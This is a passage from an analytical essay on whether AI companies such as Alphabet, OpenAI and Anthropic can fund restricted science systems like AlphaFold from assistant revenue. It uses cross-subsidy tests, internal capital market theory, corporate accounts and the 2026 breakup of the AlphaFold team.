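| Checking one protein structure | $100,000 | Mostly other laboratories |

Staff is Google's largest cost for the restricted science systems, and the least certain, because nobody outside the company knows how many people work on them or how they divide their time. Even at OpenAI's London rates, though, the cost of training one flagship assistant model would pay for more than a dozen teams working on restricted systems.

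Copying a working method costs much less than inventing one. Academic researchers rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold, trained it from scratch, and released it with its training code. They did not need an assistant's revenue because DeepMind had already paid for the years of research and published the design. The case for a wealthy parent company is therefore stronger for inventing restricted systems than for keeping existing ones available.

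### Faulhaber's tests

A cross-subsidy is harder to identify when two products share computers and staff. The economist Gerald Faulhaber gave the standard tests in *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises* (1975). He was writing about utilities that sell several services using shared equipment and set prices that just cover their total cost.

Under Faulhaber's incremental-cost test, a product receives a subsidy if it brings in less than its incremental cost, the amount that adding it raises the company's total cost. Under his stand-alone test, no product should bring in more than its stand-alone cost, the amount a company would spend to make only that product. Customers who pay more than the stand-alone cost would do better with a supplier that served only them.

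Suppose an assistant costs 100 and a science system costs 12 when made separately. One company can make both for 106 because they share some computers, software and staff. The science system earns 2.

- The incremental cost of the science is 106 − 100 = 6.
- The science earns 2, so it needs a subsidy of 6 − 2 = 4.
- To break even, the company has to earn 106 − 2 = 104 from the assistant, which is 4 more than the assistant's stand-alone cost.

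Both tests give the same subsidy of 4. The stand-alone test also shows that the subsidy might not last, because a rival that made only an assistant could charge its customers 100 in total and still break even. The hybrid developer would then have to cut its price or lose customers. In a very competitive market, it could afford the science only if its assistant was better, or cheaper to make, than its rivals'.

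The company saves 100 + 12 − 106 = 6 by making both products, which economists call economies of scope. If the restriction forbids the two sides from sharing anything, the saving disappears. The total cost rises to 112, the incremental cost of the science system rises to 12, and the subsidy rises from 4 to 10. The science system's stand-alone cost doesn't change, but the assistant's revenue now has to pay for computers and staff that the two sides used to share.

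A developer could also forbid only the sharing that threatens the restriction. Of the 6 saved in the table below, 2 come from sharing the assistant's weights and 4 from sharing computers and offices.

| What the two sides share | Total cost | Incremental cost of science | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, computers and offices | 106 | 6 | 4 |
| Computers and offices only | 108 | 8 | 6 |
| Nothing | 112 | 12 | 10 |

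AlphaFold never used the assistant's weights, so giving them up costs nothing. Giving them up would cost much more for a system that reasons about hypotheses, because the developer would have to teach a model to reason instead of starting from Gemini. The restriction is therefore more expensive for the general reasoners that Kumar and Garrabrant were worried about than for the narrow predictors that DeepMind already builds.

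Faulhaber's incremental-cost test is the only one of his tests that is much help in Alphabet's case, because Alphabet is very profitable. A utility that breaks even can cover a loss on one service only by overcharging for another, but a company with a large profit can pay for science out of that profit without raising any price. Google Search almost certainly brings in more than its stand-alone cost, but it would do so even if DeepMind closed, so this doesn't prove that people who use or advertise on Search are paying for science.

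Faulhaber also applied the tests to groups of products, because a group can need a subsidy even if each product seems to cover its own costs. Suppose a company has a search engine and adds an assistant and a science programme. The assistant has direct costs of 30 and revenue of 40, and the science programme has direct costs of 5 and revenue of 6. Both depend on AI research that costs 20, which the search engine doesn't use. Closing only one would save less than the revenue lost, since the other would still need the research. But closing both would save 55 and lose only 46 in revenue, so the search engine is covering a gap of 9.

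Search was funding both the science programme and the assistant. Someone who looked only at the science programme would miss this, and might conclude that the assistant was funding the science. Alphabet is in a similar position, except that its search engine also uses the AI research.

### Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet's revenue was $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Advertising brought in $82 billion, or about 64%. Google Cloud, which rents out computing and sells business software, brought in $30.7 billion. Another $14.3 billion came from subscriptions, apps and devices, as TheWrap (2026) reports.

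Even a generous science budget would be small next to Alphabet's revenue and research spending. If DeepMind spent $500 million a year on restricted systems, which is probably too high, that would equal about 11 hours of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development that year, according to its *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, and $500 million is less than 1% of that.

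Alphabet is nevertheless spending more cash than it takes in. Its operations produced $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Free cash flow was therefore minus $9.1 billion. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine lowered the figure, but free cash flow was also negative in the previous quarter. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that analysts expect it to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion during the third quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares.

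Alphabet can still afford AlphaFold, since it ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and securities it could sell. The hypothetical science budget of $500 million a year comes to $125 million a quarter, so cutting all of it would have closed little more than 1% of the gap. Most of the pressure on Alphabet's cash comes from data centres, which it is building largely for cloud customers and for the assistant, the product that is supposed to pay for the science.

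The cost of the science is probably included in "Alphabet-level activities", a line in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* define this line as costs that the company doesn't assign to any of its businesses. They include some shared AI research, such as the pay and computing needed to develop Alphabet's general models, as well as philanthropy and some legal, finance and personnel costs. Alphabet reported a loss on this line of $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025, mostly from shared AI research.

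Alphabet doesn't divide the line between Gemini and the science systems, or mention AlphaFold in its definition. Nor would a growing total mean that the science budget was growing, since the extra $6.2 billion in 2025 could have gone entirely to Gemini. (Isomorphic Labs falls under a separate heading, "Other Bets", and has outside investors.)

Alphabet leaves shared research out of its divisions' results, so the head of Google Cloud has no reason to complain that AlphaFold is reducing the division's profit. But this also lets Alphabet change the science budget without anyone outside noticing. It could halve its spending on restricted systems, and an investor reading the accounts would see only a slightly smaller loss in a line dominated by Gemini.

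### DeepMind's UK accounts

DeepMind's British company files its own accounts. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the latest available, reports a turnover of £1,325 million, expenses of £1,114 million and a profit after tax of £174 million. The company therefore appears to make money, even though it gives away its most famous product.

All of DeepMind's turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for its research. DeepMind sets these fees at its costs plus a margin, so it can report a profit however little its research earns from customers. OpenAI uses the same kind of arrangement in London. Its British subsidiary made a profit of £20.3 million in 2025, while the OpenAI group lost billions.

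DeepMind's earlier results depended heavily on fees from other group companies. It lost £477 million in 2019, when those fees were £266 million. In 2020 the fees rose to £826 million and DeepMind made a profit of £44 million, according to its *Directors' Report* for that year. AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, but it didn't bring in the extra £560 million. The fees rose again in 2021, to £1,365 million.

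DeepMind nominally passes Faulhaber's incremental-cost test because its revenue exceeds its costs, but Faulhaber meant revenue from customers. Payments between two parts of the same company can't show whether a product covers its costs, because the company can set them at whatever level suits its tax and accounting arrangements.

The accounts don't include the cost of most of the computers either. DeepMind's tangible assets were worth £176,000 at the end of 2024, so it doesn't own the data centres it trains on. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heat that year, an average of about 845 kilowatts, which reflects its offices. Its main cost is staff, who are formally employed by other Alphabet companies that charge DeepMind for them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts those charges at £1.01 billion in 2024.

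The total covers everyone DeepMind pays for, whether they work on Gemini, AlphaFold or something else, but excludes researchers Google pays for elsewhere. It is also an unreliable measure of overall research effort. DeepMind's turnover fell by £202 million in 2024, while Alphabet's loss on shared activities grew by more than $1 billion. DeepMind attributes the fall in its own expenses to smaller charges from other group companies.

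A change in DeepMind's stated mission may be more informative than the totals. DeepMind's *Strategic Report* for 2021 gives the mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity." By 2024 it was to build AI responsibly, benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives, with no mention of science. Companies rewrite mission statements for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about budgets, but it fits with the 2023 merger, which gave DeepMind responsibility for Google's main AI products.

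DeepMind's formal guarantee of funding is also short. Google has promised in a letter to support DeepMind for at least 12 months from the date DeepMind's directors approved the accounts. Auditors routinely ask for such letters, and Google is very unlikely to abandon DeepMind when one expires. But the letter covers DeepMind's debts as a company and would not help a science team that lost its budget to Gemini.

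### Whether Gemini pays for the science

The money for DeepMind's best-known restricted systems, AlphaFold 2 and GNoME, came mainly from search and YouTube, since advertising was by far Alphabet's largest source of income in those years. DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 in 2020, more than two years before Google released Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT. Merchant and colleagues published the GNoME results in November 2023, a week before Google announced Gemini. These systems are evidence that a rich technology company can pay for restricted science, but not that revenue from a general assistant would pay for it.

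It is much harder to say who pays now, because Alphabet doesn't report Gemini's income separately. People can get the most capable Gemini models through a Google One subscription, which Alphabet counts together with YouTube subscriptions, app sales and Pixel phones. Businesses pay for Gemini through Google Cloud, which also rents out computers and sells email and security software. According to the *Business* section of Alphabet's annual report, all 15 of its products with at least half a billion users contain Gemini models. Some of these earn money from advertising, so part of Gemini's income may count as search revenue.

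The 2025 figures suggest that advertising was still paying for both. Google Cloud's operating profit was $13.9 billion, less than the $16.8 billion loss on Alphabet-level activities, so it would not have covered the shared research even if all of it had come from Gemini. Google Services, which includes search, YouTube and consumer subscriptions, had an operating profit of $139.4 billion. The subscriptions would have helped, but Alphabet says that its businesses outside advertising generally have lower margins.

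By the third quarter of 2026 the answer was less clear. Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year and its quarterly operating profit had reached $11.1 billion. If the loss on shared activities had grown as quickly in 2026 as in 2025, it would have been about $6.7 billion a quarter, and Cloud could have covered it. Pichai calls Gemini a key driver of Cloud's growth. But Cloud also earns money by renting computers to other AI companies and selling Google's own chips, and it would keep much of that income without Gemini.

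Some of the advertising revenue should arguably be credited to Gemini too. People can now ask ChatGPT many of the questions they used to type into Google, and without a good model Google might have lost those searches and the advertising beside them. Pichai reports that AI features are leading people to search more. Nobody can measure how much Google would have lost without Gemini, so the assistant's exact earnings can't be known.

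On the published figures, Alphabet's science still relies mainly on search advertising for secure funding, and Gemini is at most a second source of support that is growing quickly. Alphabet could still pay for AlphaFold many times over from advertising if Gemini's direct sales stopped. But if advertising revenue collapsed, it would probably have to cut its spending on data centres and research sharply, however well Gemini was selling.

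DeepMind is weaker evidence for the proposal because its funding comes from Google's search advertising. Advertising also depends on predicting what people want, so the money still comes from a product that models humans. But very few companies have a search engine like Google's, and a developer whose main product is an assistant would have to support the science with much less revenue.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

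OpenAI has no older business to cover its losses. It took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, according to *Financial Times* figures cited by Világgazdaság. Its operating loss was around $8 billion even without non-cash costs. OpenAI's forecast allows for negative free cash flow totalling $278 billion between 2026 and 2030.

A company in that position can't really cross-subsidise science from its assistant, because the assistant doesn't yet cover its own costs. Suppose the assistant in Faulhaber's example earned 80 instead of 104. The company would take in 82, including the 2 from science, and spend 106. Investors would have to supply the missing 24, with 20 going to the assistant and 4 to science. They might accept this for years if they expected the assistant to become very profitable, but funding for the science would then depend on their confidence in the assistant.

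Anthropic is in a similar position because its business is selling access to Claude. Any money for a restricted science programme would have to come from Claude's profits or from investors. Either company would therefore be a better test of the proposal than Google, whose advertising revenue would confuse the result.

OpenAI and Alphabet could probably both afford a small programme. At OpenAI's London rates, the science team estimated earlier would cost £46 million a year, adding well under 1% to OpenAI's 2025 spending. But a $2 billion training run for a restricted system would equal about 15% of OpenAI's revenue that year. Alphabet could pay for the same run with about 3% of its 2025 research budget.

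### What Alphabet gets back

Alphabet gives AlphaFold predictions away, but what it gets in return should count as revenue in Faulhaber's test. In the example, the science earned 2 and needed a subsidy of 4. If the science also attracted cloud customers who added 3 to the company's profit, the subsidy would fall to 1. If they added 5, the science would need no subsidy, and the company would have a financial reason to continue it.

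Google's clearest attempt to turn science into cloud business is its work with the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to double the pace of American scientific discovery within a decade. In July 2026 Kohli and Narain announced that Google would give the programme's researchers $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units companies use to meter language model use). Researchers with awards under the programme get free access to AlphaFold 3 and DeepMind's other science systems. Separately, tens of thousands of people at the Department of Energy's laboratories, including managers and operations staff, get Gemini for Government for a year.

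The offer works much like a free trial. AlphaFold 3 gives scientists a reason to work with Google, and after a year the laboratories must decide whether to pay for an assistant their staff have got used to. The $40 million is presumably the value of the gift at Google's prices, so the gift costs Google less. Kohli and Narain don't say how much of the $40 million is for restricted systems. The two laboratory projects they describe in detail both rely on Gemini, one through AlphaEvolve and the other to calibrate microscopes.

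Google made a similar combination of offers in Britain. City AM reports that under a December 2025 agreement, British scientists get priority access to DeepMind's technology, while DeepMind develops a version of Gemini for schools and a system to reduce government paperwork. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published by the government's science and technology department (DSIT), mentions DeepMind's leadership in AI for science. That reputation may have helped Google get Gemini into classrooms, though the government might well have wanted an assistant for schools anyway.

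Evidence of commercial customers is thinner. Pichai names the drug companies Pfizer and Roche among the users of Google's AI infrastructure. Both would have obvious uses for AlphaFold, but drug companies need a lot of computing for many other reasons, and he doesn't claim that they became customers because of AlphaFold. Google also uses WeatherNext's forecasts in some of its own products, including Search, so it doesn't rely entirely on outside forecasts.

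Recruitment may be worth more than any of this. DeepMind lists failing to attract and keep talented staff as one of the main risks to its business. Some researchers would presumably accept lower pay to work at a laboratory whose founder won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, especially if they hoped to do similar work. If DeepMind's science let it pay its staff even 3% less, a figure invented for illustration, it would save about £30 million a year on the £1.01 billion in staff costs that FutureSearch reports. That would pay for most of a science team at OpenAI's London rates.

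Public reputation is the hardest benefit to price. Kohli told Shinde (2026), in *AI delivering real-world scientific outcomes*, that scientists in 180 countries have used AlphaFold. Google faces lawsuits and investigations in many of those countries, and pointing to a free tool that doctors and biologists rely on probably helps the company. AlphaFold still brings Google goodwill at little extra cost, which gives the company a reason to keep the database running even if it never builds a similar system.

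These benefits give Alphabet a reason to fund impressive science, but little reason to keep its science systems restricted. Governments, recruits and the public admire AlphaFold because it predicts protein structures well. Few of them know or care that it has no model of people. If a version of Gemini made an equally important discovery, Alphabet would gain just as much goodwill, and it could also sell that model to businesses.

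## How science teams fare against the assistant for staff and computers

Alphabet can easily afford restricted science systems. But the staff and chips needed to build them could also improve Gemini, and Google is short of both. Its executives have to decide which work gets them, and a science team can lose out to Gemini.

Economists have studied for decades how companies divide scarce resources among their units, mostly in conglomerates. They call this process an internal capital market and disagree about which units it favours.

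### Picking winners

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) compares a company's headquarters with a bank. Headquarters can move money from one project to another because it controls both, while a bank can refuse a loan but can't take money from one borrower's project to fund another's. Stein calls this reallocation "winner-picking" and argues that it can make a company more valuable even if headquarters can't raise extra money from investors. His model also implies that headquarters may do this better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects.

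Google DeepMind is very focused for a conglomerate. Its science systems and its assistant need similar chips and similar machine-learning researchers, which makes it easy to move people from one to the other.

An invented example shows what winner-picking can do to a science team. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and the value of each unit's work rises with the square root of its staff, so that each extra person adds less than the one before. For the same number of people, the assistant's work is worth three times as much as the science. With A people on the assistant and S on science, the lab's output is worth

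3√A + √S

With A people on the assistant and S on science, one more person adds about 3/(2√A) to the assistant or 1/(2√S) to the science. Headquarters does best when these are equal, which happens when A = 9S, so it puts 90 people on the assistant and 10 on science.

If the assistant becomes seven times as valuable as the science, the best split is A = 49S, or 98 people on the assistant and 2 on science. The lab's output is worth more than twice as much as before, but the science team has lost eight of its ten members even though its work is as good as ever. In general, a lab with N researchers and an assistant *a* times as valuable as the science will put N / (1 + *a*²) people on science.

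Hiring can offset this. If the assistant's income let the lab take on another 400 researchers, the science team would get 500/50 = 10 people, as many as it had at the start. Science gains from the assistant's success only if the lab's staff grows faster than 1 + *a*². The square comes from the assumption about square roots, but under most reasonable assumptions the assistant's success would still help the science team by bringing in money for more staff and hurt it by making each of them more valuable on the assistant. People who argue for funding science from an assistant usually consider only the money.

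### What a science project displaces

When chips are scarce, the real cost of using them for science is what they would have earned on other work. AlphaFold 3's main training took about 123,000 chip-hours. If each hour would have earned Google a hypothetical $10 in profit from Gemini, the run cost about $1.2 million, compared with about $370,000 at rental prices.

That is still very little for Google, and even ten times as much would not be a serious reason to stop. A chip shortage should therefore do little harm to narrow predictors like AlphaFold. It would do much more harm to a restricted system meant to reason about science in general, because training it could delay a new version of Gemini.

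Keeping staff on science can cost a company more in lost profit than in salaries. Suppose 20 protein researchers could instead improve Gemini's coding enough to raise Google Cloud's revenue by half a percent. At the third-quarter rate for 2026, that would be about $600 million a year, including more than $200 million of profit at Cloud's current margin. They would cost £46 million a year at OpenAI's London rates. The half a percent is invented, and most groups of 20 researchers wouldn't achieve it, but executives who are behind their competitors may well hope for more.

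A company is more likely to move scientists to its general assistant if their skills are useful there. An expert in measuring protein crystals would be of little use on a coding assistant. But DeepMind built AlphaFold largely through skill in designing and training neural networks, and building Gemini takes the same skill. So the researchers who matter most to a restricted science system may also be the easiest to reassign.

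### Why weak units sometimes get too much

Stein later co-wrote the best-known argument for the opposite result. Many observers thought that, in practice, conglomerates gave too much money to their weakest divisions. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) tries to explain why a chief executive would allow this. Even an executive who wants to run a large company should prefer a more valuable one of the same size, so the desire for size alone doesn't explain why money goes to the wrong divisions.

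In their explanation, a division manager can spend time running the division or looking for a better job elsewhere, for example by speaking at conferences. The manager of a weak division gives up less by searching, because an hour of his attention produces less there. Once he has a credible outside offer, the chief executive has to offer him more to stay. She can offer cash or a bigger budget for his division, which he also values.

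The lab with 100 researchers shows why the chief executive might choose the budget. If each point of output is worth $100 million, the original split of 90 and 10 produces about $3,162 million. Moving ten more people to science reduces the total by $32 million, to $3,130 million, but raises the science division's output by $131 million. Suppose the chief executive personally values the company's output at 1% of its worth, and the science manager values his division's output at the same rate. She then loses about $0.3 million of personal benefit, and he gains $1.3 million. She can therefore cut his cash pay by $1.3 million and still keep him, while investors bear nearly all of the $32 million loss.

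If companies do behave this way, restricted science would benefit. Scharfstein and Stein call the pattern "socialism" and consider it a failure, because investors would be better off without it. A hybrid developer that funds restricted systems for safety is deliberately trying to do the same thing, at least until the science pays for itself.

Some evidence supports this pattern. Scharfstein and Stein cite studies which found that a division's investment depended on the cash flow of unrelated divisions, whether or not it had the best opportunities, and that misallocation was worst where divisions' prospects differed most. Judith Chevalier objected that divisions inside conglomerates might differ from independent companies in ways the data didn't capture. A later study addressed this objection by following the same divisions before and after they left their parent companies. It found that their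 investment responded much less to their opportunities before they left.

The generosity often didn't last, though. Scharfstein's follow-up, *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998), traced a group of conglomerates from 1979 to 1994. Only 53, or 32%, were still independent and diversified at the end. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one core business, and 57 had gone to new owners or been liquidated. Takeovers were unusually common in the 1980s, and nobody is likely to take over Alphabet while its founders control most of the votes. But Alphabet's existing managers can also end a subsidy.

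The theory may also not apply to a science team inside an AI lab. The weak divisions in these studies were businesses with their own budgets, and their managers dealt directly with the chief executive. After the 2023 merger, AlphaFold was one project in a unit that also made Gemini, so its researchers could lose their project through a routine reassignment.

### Research after a merger

In *Firm Boundaries Matter*, Seru (2014) studied how joining a conglomerate affects a company's research. He compared companies that went through a friendly merger with companies whose friendly merger fell through for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. Simply comparing conglomerates with independent companies could mislead, because conglomerates may choose to buy companies that have already had their best ideas. Seru counted each company's patents and measured their novelty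 by the citations they later received.

Novelty fell by about 60% in the companies that joined conglomerates, relative to those whose mergers failed. There was no similar fall after mergers between companies in the same line of business, which suggests that mergers in general weren't the cause. The fall was larger when the new parent already regularly moved money between its divisions. Inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went through, so the decline came mainly from those who stayed. The impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half.

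Seru's explanation is that headquarters can't easily judge a new kind of research. Researchers who fear losing their budget have a reason to make their work look better than it is, and executives who know this become reluctant to fund anything very novel. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, reach a related result without assuming that anyone exaggerates or that headquarters makes mistakes. Managers who care about the funds they control may put in less effort from the start if they could lose those funds to another division.

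Koh, Wang and You (2020) find, as Seru did, that companies become less innovative after a conglomerate buys them. But they disagree with him about conglomerates as a whole, which they find get more innovation from their research spending than single-business companies do, especially when their divisions use related technologies or a senior executive coordinates their research. A conglomerate can thus do well overall while one of the laboratories it bought does worse.

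DeepMind fits Seru's average poorly. It joined Google in 2014 and developed every version of AlphaFold afterwards. Patent citations would also be a poor measure of a laboratory that publishes its best work and gives much of it away. DeepMind may have been an exception because Google gave it considerable independence until 2023. According to the abstract of *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control research budgets. If independence protected DeepMind, the merger with Google Brain removed much of that protection just as Gemini became Google's most urgent project.

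### The end of the AlphaFold team

On 29 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper analysed recent job moves, spoke to people familiar with them, and found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some of the researchers now work on projects built around Gemini, others work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, and another group went to Isomorphic Labs.

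The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors have left the company altogether. The yearly loss is less dramatic, at 5% or 6% since the AlphaFold 2 paper in July 2021, or about 12% since AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Neither rate is surprising when rival labs are offering AI researchers so much money.

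John Jumper's departure is more revealing than most. He led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared a Nobel Prize for it with Hassabis. Earlier in 2026, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to "Code Strike", a team Google assembled to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. News that Jumper was leaving for Anthropic came on 19 June, a day after Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, are also joining Anthropic.

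Pushmeet Kohli, who founded DeepMind's science group, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years its strategy had been to pursue grand challenges, with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-powered systems that assist scientists and might eventually automate parts of their work.

This looks like winner-picking, since Gemini became far more valuable to Google and some of the people who had built AlphaFold, its most admired restricted system, went to work on Gemini. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, presents the project's break-up as part of Google's focus on Gemini. "Shuts down" is too strong, because the public database and the prediction server are still available.

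Scientists outside DeepMind reacted calmly to the breakup of the AlphaFold team. *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* quotes John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, calling the decision "not surprising". DeepMind had chosen protein structure because it could tell clearly whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Other researchers have already reproduced and extended much of the work. Moult also named problems that remain, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they function and how molecules bind to them, but DeepMind had not set out to solve those.

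A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier, while the *Financial Times* put most of the reassignments within the past year. Both can be true if "many" means fewer than half, but they suggest different causes. Researchers who left in 2024 and early 2025, after finishing AlphaFold 3, were probably just moving to their next project. Those who moved in 2026 did so while Google was struggling to keep up. By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June launch target, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

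DeepMind hasn't published how many of the reassigned researchers went to Gemini and how many went to new restricted systems, the figures that would settle the matter. The moves to genomics and fusion count in DeepMind's favour, since AlphaGenome and the fusion controller are the sort of systems the proposal is meant to support. Enzyme design counts for or against DeepMind depending on whether the designers use a dedicated model or Gemini.

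The completed goal is a good explanation for why the team ended but a poor one for where Jumper went. A company that wanted another AlphaFold would be unlikely to put the man who led the last one on a coding assistant. He may have asked for the move, but he would have done so in a company where Gemini was plainly the priority. His case also fits badly with Scharfstein and Stein's theory. With a Nobel Prize and rivals eager to hire him, Jumper had about as strong an outside offer as any scientist could. On that theory, Google should have tried to keep him by giving him a bigger science budget, but any such attempt failed.

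AlphaFold may always have depended on one executive's enthusiasm. Scharfstein and Stein allow for "pet" projects, which a chief executive funds because they bring her unusually large personal rewards. Hassabis reportedly pursued a Nobel Prize as one of DeepMind's business objectives, and surprised his staff by not prioritizing a financial trading project that might have earned money. Despite his support for science, the AlphaFold team broke up while he was in charge, and he gave up day-to-day management a week after news of the breakup came out. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told staff that his "primary focus" was the Gemini roadmap, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis may still be able to protect the science as Alphabet's chief scientist, but he no longer decides who works on what.

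The departure of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was announced the same day. He left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet is investing in it and will supply its computing. The arrangement resembles a pattern in Seru's data, where conglomerates made more use of alliances and joint ventures after buying a company, apparently to make up for the research they were losing inside. Dean told the *New York Times* that outside Google his team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. But Discovery Loop's aims are too broad for a restricted system, so it would not be a substitute for AlphaFold.

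Losing the team matters more for future systems than for AlphaFold itself. Building a new predictor takes a group of researchers years of work on a single scientific problem, and DeepMind no longer relies on that approach alone.

### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went through something similar three years earlier. A team of about a dozen scientists under Alexander Rives had built ESMFold, a protein structure predictor that competed with AlphaFold 2. Its language model learned from millions of amino-acid sequences, through much the same fill-in exercise as AlphaFold 2, and wasn't trained on human writing, so ESMFold was a restricted system. It skipped AlphaFold's slow search for related sequences, which let the team predict more than 600 million structures in about two weeks on roughly 2,000 graphics chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2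 million.

Meta cut the team in the spring of 2023, during a wave of lay-offs. The *Financial Times* reported the closure that August and described it as part of a shift from purely scientific projects to AI products that could make money. Meta made a profit of $39 billion that year, so it could have afforded a dozen scientists. It had not yet launched its own assistant, but it was hurrying to build generative AI products, and that was apparently enough reason to drop the protein work.

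Rives and several colleagues continued the work at a company they founded, EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in 2024 and released a larger protein model, ESM3. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, the research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, with Rives as head of science. Zuckerberg's philanthropy is now paying for the kind of research that his company dropped. A philanthropy that sells no product has no assistant team competing for the same researchers, although its funders can still change their minds about what to support.

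Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, started OpenAI for Science in 2025 to apply GPT-5, a general model, to hard problems in physics, biology and chemistry. The unit was never restricted. In January 2026 it launched Prism, a web app for researchers to work with AI. On 17 April Weil announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was "decentralizing" the unit into its other research teams. Mint (2026) reports that OpenAI closed Prism and moved the roughly ten people behind it to Codex, its coding product.

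According to The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI had just raised $122 billion when it was ending its science unit, one of several "side quests" it was dropping. Even after raising this record sum, the company evidently had to choose between projects, because computing capacity was scarcer than money. A month earlier it had decided to shut down Sora, its video app, because it lacked the computing capacity, as The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reports. It was concentrating on coding and business customers to win back ground from Anthropic.

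Yet OpenAI kept working on science. In the same week it announced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for research in biochemistry, drug discovery and medicine. As the name suggests, GPT-Rosalind almost certainly builds on OpenAI's general models, in which case it has a human model too. Sharing that base makes it much easier to sustain than AlphaFold's successors would be. Improvements to the general model can also improve the science product, so OpenAI needs only a small group to adapt it and can spread the rest of the work across the company. A restricted system doesn't benefit from those improvements. The company has to design it, collect its data and train it separately, and can see exactly how many people it would free by stopping.

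Anthropic also launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, in 2026. It relies on Claude, so it isn't restricted either. The arrival of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel could change that. If Anthropic lets them build another protein predictor, a general assistant will be paying for restricted science without revenue from a search engine, as the proposal describes. If they work on Claude, the assistant business will have taken three of the most accomplished builders of restricted systems away from that work.

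Weil went on to found Warp Sciences, which announced $215 million in funding on 22 October 2026 at a valuation of $865 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. Once drug researchers find a promising molecule, they often have to make hundreds or thousands of variants to improve it, and American drug companies have long sent that work to China. Warp plans to do it in an automated laboratory in the United States. It has raised almost $11 million for each of its about 20 staff. Investors will pay for science outside an assistant company when it solves a problem that drug companies already spend money on.

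It is hard to say whether Warp's models will be restricted. Weil argues that existing frontier models have done little for chemistry because they weren't trained on enough experimental data, and Warp intends to train its own. But it will collect part of that data from chemists wearing cameras and pressure-sensing gloves. A model trained on the recordings would capture something about how people move and what a chemist is likely to do next. That is a very limited model of humans, far short of representing what the chemist believes or could be talked into. Warp might also start from another developer's general model, which would matter much more.

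| System | Developer | Restricted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Google DeepMind | Yes | DeepMind broke up the team but keeps the database and server running |
| ESMFold | Meta | Yes | Meta cut the team in 2023, and its members continued elsewhere |
| Prism | OpenAI | No | OpenAI closed it in April 2026 and moved its team to Codex |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Almost certainly not | OpenAI launched it in April 2026 |
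| Claude Science | Anthropic | No | Anthropic launched it in 2026 |
| Chemistry models | Warp Sciences | Unclear | Warp is still building its laboratory |

Only two of these systems were clearly restricted, and both lost their dedicated teams while their parent companies were very profitable. A rich parent company is therefore not enough to keep a restricted science team together, though two cases can't establish a rule, especially as DeepMind's team had reached its goal.

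### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, is the usual example of a company paying for great science over a long period. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. Bell Labs scientists invented the transistor in 1947, Claude Shannon published his theory of information there in 1948, and two of its astronomers later detected the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

AT&T's local telephone companies paid it a small percentage of their revenue, and part of that funded research at Bell Labs. Regulators set telephone charges to cover the companies' approved costs plus a reasonable return, and they generally accepted research as one of those costs. If AT&T cut its research budget, it could expect regulators to lower the charges eventually, so shareholders had little to gain from a cut. Most customers had only one telephone company, so they couldn't switch. In Faulhaber's terms,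 AT&T could charge more than the stand-alone cost of telephone service without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

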